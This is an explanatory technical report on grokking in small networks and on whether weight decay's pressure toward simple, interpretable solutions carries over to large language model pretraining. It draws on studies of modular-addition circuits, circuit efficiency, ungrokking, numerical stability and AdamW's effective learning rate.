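# Does grokking-style simplicity pressure operate in large language model pretraining?

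## What grokking is and what is being asked about large models

Grokking is generalisation to held-out examples that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training examples. Researchers at OpenAI named it in 2022, after training very small networks on arithmetic tables. The networks soon reproduced every entry they had trained on but could not fill in the missing ones. After much more training with no apparent progress, they filled in the missing entries almost perfectly. Researchers have since found that some of these networks had replaced memorised answers with a compact algorithm. The usual explanation is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

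Large language models are also trained with weight decay, but on trillions of words of text, most of which are used about once. Researchers don't yet know whether a similar pressure towards simple solutions acts on them.

### The original experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on tables of binary operations. One table holds every sum modulo 97, where counting restarts at 0 after 96. They used a random fraction of the entries for training and kept the rest for validation. They represented each number as an abstract symbol without digits, so the network could learn how the symbols relate only from the equations. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters (trainable weights).

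The best-known curve in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" comes from division modulo 97, with half of the division table in the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Stopping the run at step 50,000 would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

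The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network was trained on 25–30% of a table of products of permutations, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tracked each other closely. For one cubic operation, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the table. Grokking with a long delay therefore occurs when the training set is only a little larger than the minimum the network needs to generalise.

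In this first study, weight decay helped generalisation more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and it more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other interventions. But they ran the famous division experiment without it, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, so an explicit penalty on large weights cannot explain why the network eventually generalised in that run. The likely explanation is implicit regularisation, meaning a preference among solutions that comes from the optimiser, noise or the architecture.

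### The modular-addition circuit

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the standard example of grokking that produces a solution people can understand. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, for 40,000 epochs (passes over the training set). The network fitted its training pairs quickly and reached nearly full accuracy on the others after about 10,000 epochs. They then analyzed the trained weights to work out how it did the addition.

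The network turns addition into rotation. It places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113 by storing the cosine and sine of that angle, and does the same for b. It then combines these values using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching formula for the sine, to get the position of a + b on the circle. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums wrap around at 113 automatically. For every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest only when c is the right answer. A single circle would give some wrong answers nearly the same score, so the network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. The five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Splitting a signal into waves of different frequencies is called Fourier analysis, so this circuit (a part of a network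 that carries out one identifiable computation) is usually described as a Fourier algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which would be unlikely if the network relied mainly on something else. The description is imperfect, since a single frequency accounts well for 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network but less well for the rest.

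Knowing the frequencies also let them follow the memorising solution and the general solution separately during training. They found three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The error on the training pairs falls. The five frequencies play no part yet.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test error both stay flat. Inside, the network's answers on the training pairs come to depend more and more on the five frequencies, and the sum of the squared weights falls.
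- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The network sheds what remains of the memorised answers, the squared weights drop sharply, and the test error collapses.

The jump in test accuracy thus comes late in a gradual change, when the general circuit is already in place. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, since the finished circuit fits the data with smaller weights than the memorised answers require. Their networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularisation. This is in slight tension with the division run of Power and colleagues, though the results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks differ and the division run went on for 25 times as many steps. Still, grokking clearly can't be equated with the effect of weight decay.

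Even for this tiny network, part of the explanation is unsettled. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that Fourier features emerge in two-layer networks through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features with a favorable start come to dominate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), published eight months later, says it is still not fully clear why training arrives at Fourier structure. It objects that a theory which begins by breaking the weights into Fourier components assumes what it needs to explain. Researchers can read the circuit once it exists, but predicting it from the data and training procedure alone is harder, and extrapolating to language models requires that kind of prediction.

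### Parameter norm and the AdamW update

The "simplicity" in these experiments mostly means a small parameter norm: square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. Both the toy experiments and much of language model training rely on the same optimiser, AdamW, which at each step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · (normalised gradient)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each weight's average by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that all weights move at roughly similar speeds. The first term on the right multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, regardless of the data. The second term improves the fit to the data.

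With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step. A weight changed only by this decay would shrink by about 63% in 1,000 steps. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical. In the PyTorch software library, however, the decay depends on the product ηλ, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains, so the two values of λ can't be compared without taking η into account.

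Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). Before then, the common practice was to add a penalty on the squared norm of the weights to the training objective. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to shrinking the weights. Under Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, it is not, because the optimiser rescales the penalty along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW applies the shrinkage outside the rescaling, so all weights shrink by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that no setting of the old penalty reproduces this effect for an optimiser that rescales gradients unevenly. Weight decay is often described as making training minimise "error plus squared norm", but this is only an approximation for networks trained with AdamW.

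### What changes in language model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage in the making of a language model. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens the training loss is

−(1/n) Σ log p(token j | all tokens before j),

which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed.

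Toy networks see the same few thousand examples over and over. In the experiment of Nanda and colleagues, the network trained on every pair 40,000 times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) stress in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that language model pretraining often takes only one epoch, which changes what it means to fit the training data. A toy network that has fitted its training data can predict examples it has met many times. In one-pass pretraining, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss mostly measures performance on new text. Li and colleagues observe that the loss on some passages can settle at a low value before training has even reached them. Repetition cannot explain this, so the model must be combining things it learned elsewhere, which many earlier studies would have counted as generalisation.

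Pretraining also has no natural split between training and validation examples of a given task, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. A model learns grammar, for example, from ordinary text rather than from a set of grammar examples with some held back. Both groups therefore had to construct a substitute. Li and colleagues compare the loss on pretraining text with benchmark scores after a short round of fine-tuning. Muckatira and colleagues sort grammar test sentences by whether the decisive phrase had occurred word for word in the training text. A delay measured in either way could be real and still be a different phenomenon from the delay in the division experiment.

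### Three separate questions

Discussions of grokking in large models tend to move between different claims without distinguishing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, goes within a page from modular addition to suggesting that over-training can shift models "from memorization to understanding", and presents this as relevant to the shortage of high-quality text. This combines claims about when models generalize, which solution training favors, and what that solution is like, each of which needs its own evidence.

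**Is generalisation delayed in pretraining?** Generalisation is delayed if performance on unseen cases lags behind performance on seen ones. Such lags have many causes, so a lag in a language model would be interesting, but we could not infer its cause from the lag alone. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with no layers or circuits to discover. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. In that model, the weight on the useful feature can come close to its correct value while test accuracy stays low, because leftover fitting of irrelevant features interferes.

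One question about large models is whether their pretraining involves simplicity pressure, meaning any feature of training that favours a simpler network among those that fit the data about equally well. This pressure can act without a visible delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained more than a thousand small networks to judge whether the first three digits of a string of 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks kept their memorised answers. A moderate amount produced grokking. With more still, training and test error fell together, so the delay disappeared even though the pressure was stronger. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, removed most of the delay on an arithmetic task by holding the parameter norm at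 a small value throughout training. The presence or absence of a delay is therefore poor evidence about whether simplicity pressure is acting, so we can't infer much from the smooth loss curves of language models.

**Does that pressure yield parts that people can understand?** A network can be compact, meaning that a few numbers can describe it, and still not divide into parts that someone could understand and test one at a time. A compressed computer file, for example, is compact but unreadable. For the toy task with 1s and 0s, Pearce and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero and leaves a tidy network. They note that the more usual penalty on squared weights favours many small weights and left redundant neurons on this task. Even on a problem with only three relevant digits, two reasonable notions of "simple" produced networks that were not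 equally easy to understand.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms that people can follow, and the modular-addition circuit is one of its best-known results. The circuit is also cited outside the field. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to illustrate how a model can move from rote memorisation to grasping the underlying principle. Nanda is more guarded. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that first presented the circuit, he counts the result as proof that such work is possible, but adds that a small model on a clean task made the job "unusually easy" and that people often overrate the result. The 2023 paper similarly cautions that larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits on much harder tasks,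 and that analysing even this small model took a great deal of manual effort.

If simplicity pressure operates at scale and favours decomposable solutions, then training makes models easier to interpret. Large models may already contain clean mechanisms, and the failure to find more of them would suggest that interpretability tools are too weak, which would be a reason to keep building them. Such pressure would also support a hope behind the work of Nanda and colleagues, that measuring a half-formed circuit could reveal a new capability before it appears in a model's behaviour.

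If the pressure is absent or weak, the toy circuits are clear because of conditions that pretraining lacks: a few thousand examples repeated thousands of times, strong weight decay, and a task with one exact rule. Researchers should then expect large models to hold many partial and overlapping mechanisms. They would also need to confirm that a method that works on modular addition also works on a real language model before relying on it.

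## Why weight decay favours a compact solution in toy models

The weight-decay explanation of grokking depends on five conditions:

1. A memorising solution fits the training data first.
2. A general solution reaches the same loss with a lower parameter norm.
3. Once the network has fitted the data, the gradient of the loss is so small that weight decay steers.
4. Training lasts long enough for the decay to act.
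5. The solution with the lower norm is also compact and decomposable, meaning that people can understand and test its parts one at a time.

If the first four conditions hold, the network should replace its memorised answers with a rule. They don't guarantee condition 5, because the norm measures only the size of the weights, not their organisation. Interpretability researchers care most about condition 5, so it needs separate evidence.

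### How much norm a solution needs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) made condition 2 precise in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A classifier gives every candidate answer a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the network already ranks the right answer first on every training example, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 changes none of its answers but makes it more confident, which always lowers the training loss. The easiest way to get larger logits is to enlarge the weights, but weight decay shrinks them, so training settles where the two effects balance.

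Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. When a memorising circuit and a general circuit both get every training example right, the network can rely less on one and more on the other without changing the training loss. Only the norm changes, so weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

They also worked out how far this shift should go. Let Pᵢ be the norm that circuit i needs to produce logits of a standard size, and let wᵢ be the factor by which the network scales that circuit's output. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. The scaled circuit therefore has norm wᵢ^(1/κ) · Pᵢ, and training minimises

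training loss + (α/2) · Σ (wᵢ^(1/κ) · Pᵢ)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share, with wᵢ proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The proof assumes that all the circuits give identical logits on the training data.

Varma and colleagues simulated the competition with two fixed lookup tables to check that efficiency and learning speed are enough to produce grokking. A general table had the right answer for every input, while a memorising table was right on the training examples and confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could only adjust how strongly each table contributed. When the general table needed half the norm of the memorising table but learned more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When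 both learned at the same speed, the test loss fell without delay.

This simulation used κ = 1.2. At that value, by the formula above, the memorising table keeps an eighth of the general table's weight even at the optimum, so weight decay can favour the general solution without completely removing the memorised answers.

### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

A network that has learned the rule for addition already gives the right answer for a new training pair, so its weights need not change, whereas a network that memorises has to store one more answer. The norm of the memorising solution should therefore grow with the size of the training set while the norm of the general solution stays the same. The critical dataset size is the amount of data above which the general solution has the smaller norm.

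To illustrate the crossover with invented numbers, suppose a general circuit needs a squared norm of 1,000 to reach a given level of confidence, and each memorised answer adds 1 to the squared norm.

| Training examples | Squared norm if memorising | Squared norm if general | Weight decay favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 1,000 | memorising |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | the general solution |

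Here the critical dataset size is 1,000. Doubling λ doubles the penalty on both solutions, so the critical size stays the same. With 4,000 examples, the memorising solution has twice the norm of the general one (about 63 against 32), the same ratio as in the simulation with the two tables.

Varma and colleagues measured how much parameter norm each solution needs in modular addition by training networks that contained only one of the two. They produced memorising networks by training on random answers, which leave no rule to find. They produced general networks by training on large parts of the addition table and keeping those in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorising networks needed more norm to produce logits of a given size as the training set grew, while the general ones needed about the same norm throughout. But results varied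 widely between random starting points, and some memorising networks needed less norm than some general ones to produce logits of the same size.

Experiments with random answers may also overstate the weight norm needed to memorise real sums. Varma and colleagues note that a network can store a + b and b + a as a single fact. It can't do this when the answers are random. For real sums, the crossover would therefore move to a larger dataset but would not disappear, because the norm needed still grows as the network memorises more of the table.

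### Networks that lose the rule again

The efficiency account predicts that if a network has already grokked and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical dataset size, it will switch from the rule it learned to memorising, even though the rule still works perfectly. The switch should happen because memorising is more efficient on a dataset that small. Varma and colleagues named this "ungrokking" before looking for it.

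They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs dropped from perfect to nearly zero, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect. As the theory predicts, this drop, called ungrokking, happened within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and changing the weight decay strength λ hardly affected that range. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of these λ again made little difference to the dataset size at which it happened.

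This is the best evidence for condition 2. Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but Varma and colleagues only removed examples, so new material did not cause the forgetting. A theory in which the rule is merely hard to find would not explain it either, because the network had already found the rule.

Varma and colleagues expected the two solutions to be evenly matched near the critical size. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs (roughly 12–16% of the table), at least six clearly ended at middling test accuracy. In another run, with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. They suspect the network had found an even more efficient version of the general circuit.

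The critical size also depends on the network's earlier training. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked on the full table kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an "oversimplified" concept. Condition 2 compares the circuits that training actually finds, which may not be the most efficient ones possible. For a language model, it is harder still to say which data should count towards the critical size of a particular rule.

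### Why the change takes a time of order 1/λ

Efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, but conditions 3 and 4 concern how it gets there and how long it takes. A model with two weights and the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² shows the mechanism. It fits the data perfectly whenever the weights add up to 2. If the weights start at (4, 0), the gradient lowers both by the same amount and quickly brings them to about (3, −1). Weight decay then keeps pulling both weights towards zero while the gradient keeps restoring their sum, so they move along the line of perfect solutions towards (1, 1), which has the smallest norm. The difference between the weights shrinks as 4e^(−λt). With λ = 0.001, fitting takes about one unit of time, but the difference takes 1,000 units to shrink by 63%.

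Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two phases occur for a broad class of losses F. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

In the limit of small weight decay λ, the weights first follow the path they would have taken without it, until they reach a connected set of points where the gradient of F is zero. Then, at a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift along this set in whichever direction lowers their norm fastest.

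Measuring time in units of 1/λ shows why. With s = λt, the equation becomes

dw/ds = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w)

For small λ, the last term is very large away from the set of solutions, so the loss immediately undoes any step that worsens the fit. Only the part of the decay that points along the set has a lasting effect. Condition 3 can therefore be made more precise: the loss must be flat along the path from one solution to the other, though it can be steep in other directions. The efficiency argument also depends on this flatness, because in it the network trades one circuit for another at constant training loss.

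The theorem has important limits:

- It concerns optimisation and does not itself imply that test loss improves. In the example with two weights, if the true rule happened to be (3, −1), weight decay would pull the network away from the right answer.
- The drift can end at a point where no small step along the set lowers the norm, even if a solution with a much smaller norm exists elsewhere.
- The theorem assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because there the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues belongs to this excluded group.

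For modular addition, the support for the 1/λ rule therefore comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues started with a rough calculation. If only decay acts on the weights, their norm shrinks as e^(−λt), so it takes a time ln(w₀/w_c)/λ to fall from its initial value w₀ to a value w_c at which the network generalises. They then trained the same kind of one-layer transformer as Nanda and colleagues with different values of λ, and found that the number of steps before generalisation was roughly proportional to 1/λ over about two orders of magnitude. On images of handwritten digits, the rule held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the rule predicts, and Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit regularisation may have helped.

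With AdamW, weight decay acts on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which was 1,000 steps in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues. Their network took about ten times that long to generalise, so condition 4 can require many multiples of this timescale.

Condition 3 requires a small gradient, but how small is harder to determine. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* derives an upper bound on the delay under gradient descent with weight decay.

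 The bound in this 2026 paper assumes that, after memorisation,

‖∇L‖ ≤ c · ηλ‖θ‖, with c below 1,

where L is the training loss and θ stands for all the weights. Since the gradient moves the weights by η‖∇L‖ and decay moves them by ηλ‖θ‖, this makes the gradient step smaller than the decay step by at least a factor of η. That is a strict requirement. It is also hard to apply to AdamW, whose rescaling lets even a tiny gradient move the weights at normal speed if it keeps pointing the same way.

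### Grokking without weight decay

The division run of Power and colleagues was an early case of grokking without weight decay, and later experiments have produced many more.

Liu and colleagues produced grokking on tasks where it does not normally appear by increasing the size of the initial weights. In their account, training loss is low for any weight norm above a certain value, while test loss is low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts with very large weights can fit the training data outside this range and then has to move into it to generalise. With larger initial weights and 1,000 training images instead of 60,000, a network that classified handwritten digits fitted its training data long before it generalised. They also trained a network on 200 molecules to predict a physical property, starting from three times the standard weights. Test loss dropped sharply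 after about 10,000 steps even without weight decay (λ = 0). With standard initial weights there was no such delay.

These results link the delay to the norm but don't establish that the norm causes it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says the correlation is widely observed but the causal relationship is unclear.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) argues that large initial weights matter because they make training "lazy". The network fits the data while its internal features barely change, so it behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. If those features suit the task poorly, the network can fit its training examples but not generalise. On this view, a network groks when it starts in the lazy regime and only later enters the "rich" regime, where its features change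 and it learns useful ones.

Their main example is a network that learns a quadratic function of one hidden direction in its input. At first the network relies on its initial features, which are mostly linear, and the test error rises. Later its weights turn towards the hidden direction, and the test error falls. The network is trained without weight decay, and its weight norm increases throughout. They saw the same pattern of late generalisation and rising norm in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic.

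Kumar and colleagues then separated the effect of laziness from that of the weight norm. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier without changing the initial weights. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing only this constant, both on handwritten digits and in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialisation, and that researchers can avoid grokking by starting the network in the rich regime instead of waiting for it to get there.

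However, the modular-arithmetic counterexample is easier than the standard task. It uses numbers modulo 23, trains on 90% of all pairs, and replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. Kumar and colleagues also accept that weight decay may help networks leave the lazy regime. Their results show that grokking can happen without weight decay, but they do not show that decay is unimportant when it is used.

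In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied the standard loss and found a more mundane reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit exceeds all the others by about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the sum in the softmax. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit receives no gradient. When this happens on enough training examples, learning stops.

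Networks drift into this state because enlarging the logits keeps lowering the loss after they have fitted the data. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon point largely along the existing weights, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers. They tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Higher precision.** Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers postponed the failure and let test accuracy rise further.
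- **A different softmax.** They replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks then grokked on three standard tasks without any regularisation, while their norm rose substantially.
- **A different update.** They removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. The delay disappeared, and a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

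Weight decay counteracts the same growth by shrinking the weights along their current direction at every step. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is its main role in grokking. Rounding errors may therefore partly explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to grok without regularisation, and the failure may not be evidence that only weight decay favours the general solution.

This explanation fits the experiments without weight decay better than the efficiency account does. But it does not obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network that already generalises loses the rule because its training set has shrunk. The two accounts are compatible, because weight decay could both keep learning going and favour the more efficient circuit.

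### What grokking requires and what a clean circuit requires

Condition 1 is essential because without early memorisation there is no delay to explain. But whether it is met can depend on details that have little to do with the rule. In the standard set-up, every number has its own input unit, which makes individual pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues instead represented each number by a random 14-bit string, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together, without regularisation.

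Condition 2 is not essential if it refers to the total norm, because the norm rose in several networks that grokked. This is only partly a problem for the efficiency account, which concerns the norm needed for logits of a given size. A network may become more efficient even as its norm and logits both grow. This could apply to the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with their modified softmax, but it is less convincing for those of Kumar and colleagues, because squared error gives the outputs a fixed target size. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that implicit regularisation adds to the effect of weight decay. To test that suggestion, researchers would have to specify what this regularisation minimises, since it is evidently not always the norm.

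Without weight decay, condition 3 is reversed. The loss gradient must not vanish, because nothing else can move the network towards the general solution. Some version of condition 4 always applies, because the network needs time to change, but the 1/λ rule can't determine how long that takes when λ is zero.

A network can grok before its circuit is clean, because it can reach perfect test accuracy as soon as its general circuit outweighs the memorised answers, even if many of those answers remain in the weights. Conditions 2 and 3 predict the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues observed. These conditions and enough training time therefore matter much more for a clean circuit than for late generalisation. High test accuracy in a network trained without weight decay does not show that a similar cleanup happened.

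Condition 5 plays no part in producing grokking, and a low norm supports the condition only in some cases. Boursier and colleagues give an example in which a low norm does lead to a compact solution. They trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The table had rank 3, meaning that adding together three patterns of rows and columns could reproduce it exactly. The model represented the table as a product UVᵀ of two matrices with ten columns each, so it could use up to ten patterns. It fitted the known entries almost at once using many patterns, but got the others wrong. Weight decay then slowly shrank all but three of the patterns towards zero, and the model recovered the whole table. This happened because the model was a product of two matrices, and minimising the sum of squared weights in such a product favours low rank.

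The result is compact but not necessarily decomposable, because rotating the columns of U and V together changes neither the product nor the norm. Weight decay therefore does not favour a version in which each column holds one meaningful pattern over one in which every column mixes all three. Someone inspecting the columns one by one could find the first version easy to understand and the second baffling, even though both compute the same function.

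Varma and colleagues proved their theorem for a family of norms, including the sum of absolute weights. When that sum is the penalty, the best solution uses a single circuit whenever κ is at least 1, whereas the usual squared penalty requires κ to be at least 2. The two penalties can also favour different circuits. This fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that penalising absolute weights gave tidier networks than penalising squared ones. In modular addition, the task itself makes the solution easier to take apart, because each frequency contributes a separate wave that researchers can remove and test.

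## What weight decay does in one-pass pretraining, and how strongly it is set

Weight decay can replace memorised answers with a rule only if it steers training once the network has fitted the data (condition 3) and training lasts long enough for the decay to act (condition 4). Language model training meets condition 4 more often than the usual small value of λ suggests. Condition 3 is harder to meet, because a language model never finishes fitting its data. Experiments also suggest that decay affects the loss mainly by changing the effective learning rate, which is the step size relative to the weights' size.

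### GPT-2 with and without weight decay

OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2020 that they used weight decay in GPT-3 to provide "a small amount of regularization". Regularisation here means accepting a slightly worse fit to the training data in exchange for better performance on new data. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested whether weight decay has this effect in one-pass pretraining.

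They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each of the 50,000 training steps used 256 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 billion tokens, or 26 per parameter. They used the AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006 and then fell to a tenth of that, and compared weight decay values of λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

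The gap between training loss and validation loss stayed close to zero throughout training for every λ, and the same was true of a model with 774 million parameters. If decay worked as a regulariser, removing it should have opened a gap. In the smaller model, the same training loss gave the same validation loss at every λ. These results are unsurprising, since a model has little opportunity to overfit text that it sees once.

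Decay did help, but by lowering the training loss itself. The runs with λ = 0.1 and 0.3 had a higher loss than the run without decay for much of training, then a lower one towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed this pattern in 2022 in larger models, where decay became useful only after about 80% of the steps and lowered the final loss by about 0.02. D'Angelo and colleagues found that step sizes alone can explain this late benefit, so it need not be a faint version of grokking, in which decay slowly clears out memorised material.

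Their experiments on images show that the effect of weight decay depends on how often the data repeat. They trained image classifiers for 5 million steps each on sets of 10,000 to 5 million images, so some networks saw every image about 500 times and others only once. When the images repeated many times, networks trained with decay still fit every training image but had lower test error. With a single pass, there was no gap between training and test error for decay to reduce, and it only made training slightly faster.

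### Weight decay as a change of learning rate

The effective learning rate follows from the AdamW update, which turns the weights w into (1 − ηλ)w − ηu, where u is the normalised gradient. Write w as its length ‖w‖ times its direction v, and take the length outside the bracket:

w_new = (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ · [ v − (η / ((1 − ηλ)‖w‖)) · u ]

The factor in front of the bracket changes only the length of the weights. The bracket sets their new direction, and the gradient step inside it has size η/((1 − ηλ)‖w‖). In the GPT-2 run with λ = 0.1, ηλ was at most 0.00006, so the step size is almost exactly η/‖w‖. Halving the length of the weights therefore turns their direction as fast as doubling the learning rate would, so decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights small.

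D'Angelo and colleagues derived this using the sign of the gradient in place of Adam's rescaled gradient. To test it, they recorded η/‖w‖ throughout the runs with decay, then trained new models with λ = 0, adjusting the learning rate at each step so that η/‖w‖ followed the recorded values. The new loss curves matched the originals throughout, including the late improvement. Runs that instead matched η/‖w‖², the appropriate quantity for plain gradient descent, diverged early.

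So a suitable learning-rate schedule can reproduce the whole effect of decay on the loss without any penalty on large weights. To explain why the benefit arrives late, D'Angelo and colleagues use a standard bound for gradient descent on a simple linear problem:

excess error ≲ (1 − ημ)^t · ‖w₀ − w\*‖² + ησ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w\* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² the noise in the gradients. A larger η shrinks the first term faster, so the influence of the starting point fades sooner, but it also raises the second term, which comes from noise. A run with weight decay has a higher effective learning rate than one without, so noise keeps its loss higher for most of training. When the learning rate falls at the end, the noise term shrinks and the loss shows the faster progress on the first term. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this by continuing training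 from intermediate points with a tiny learning rate. Some models that had the higher loss at first ended up with the lower one.

The match holds only with 32-bit numbers. Most language model training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, the matched runs without decay diverged midway. In a separate test with passages of 1,024 tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training and never recovered. Adding decay or using 32-bit numbers kept training stable. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep weight decay even if a schedule could replace its effect on the loss. That reason concerns rounding errors, much like the one Prieto and colleagues proposed for toy networks, rather than a preference for simple solutions.

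D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run truly large experiments, and they report no error bars for their language models.

### Why a small norm need not mean a simple network

According to the efficiency account, a network needs a larger parameter norm to give more confident answers. This is only partly true of a transformer, because its normalisation layers rescale vectors to a standard size before passing them on. Suppose a set of weights turns some input into the vector (3, 4), and the next layer divides by the vector's length, giving (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the weights gives (6, 8), which the layer also turns into (0.6, 0.8). Such weights are called scale-invariant, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged.

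The efficiency argument fails for scale-invariant weights. In Varma and colleagues' formula, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. For scale-invariant weights κ is zero, so decay can shrink them a thousandfold without weakening any memorised answer.

In *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) proved a theorem about training a fully scale-invariant network twice with AdamW on the same data. The second run uses a λ ten times larger, and a learning rate and initial weights ten times smaller. (AdamW's small constant that prevents division by zero must also be ten times larger.) At every step, the weights in the second run are then exactly a tenth of those in the first, and the two networks give identical outputs. The second network would look a hundred times simpler if judged by its squared norm, although it computes the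 same function.

The norm that such weights reach is largely a product of the training settings. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analysed a weight vector with C entries whose gradients are mostly noise. A noisy step is, on average, perpendicular to the vector and so makes it slightly longer, in the way that the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is longer than either side. Decay makes the vector shorter. On average, the squared length changes as follows:

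‖w_new‖² ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)‖w‖² + η²C

The two effects balance when ‖w‖ = √(ηC/2λ). From then on the vector keeps turning while its length stays about the same, which is why Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. The average turn per step, in radians, is

√(2ηλ · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

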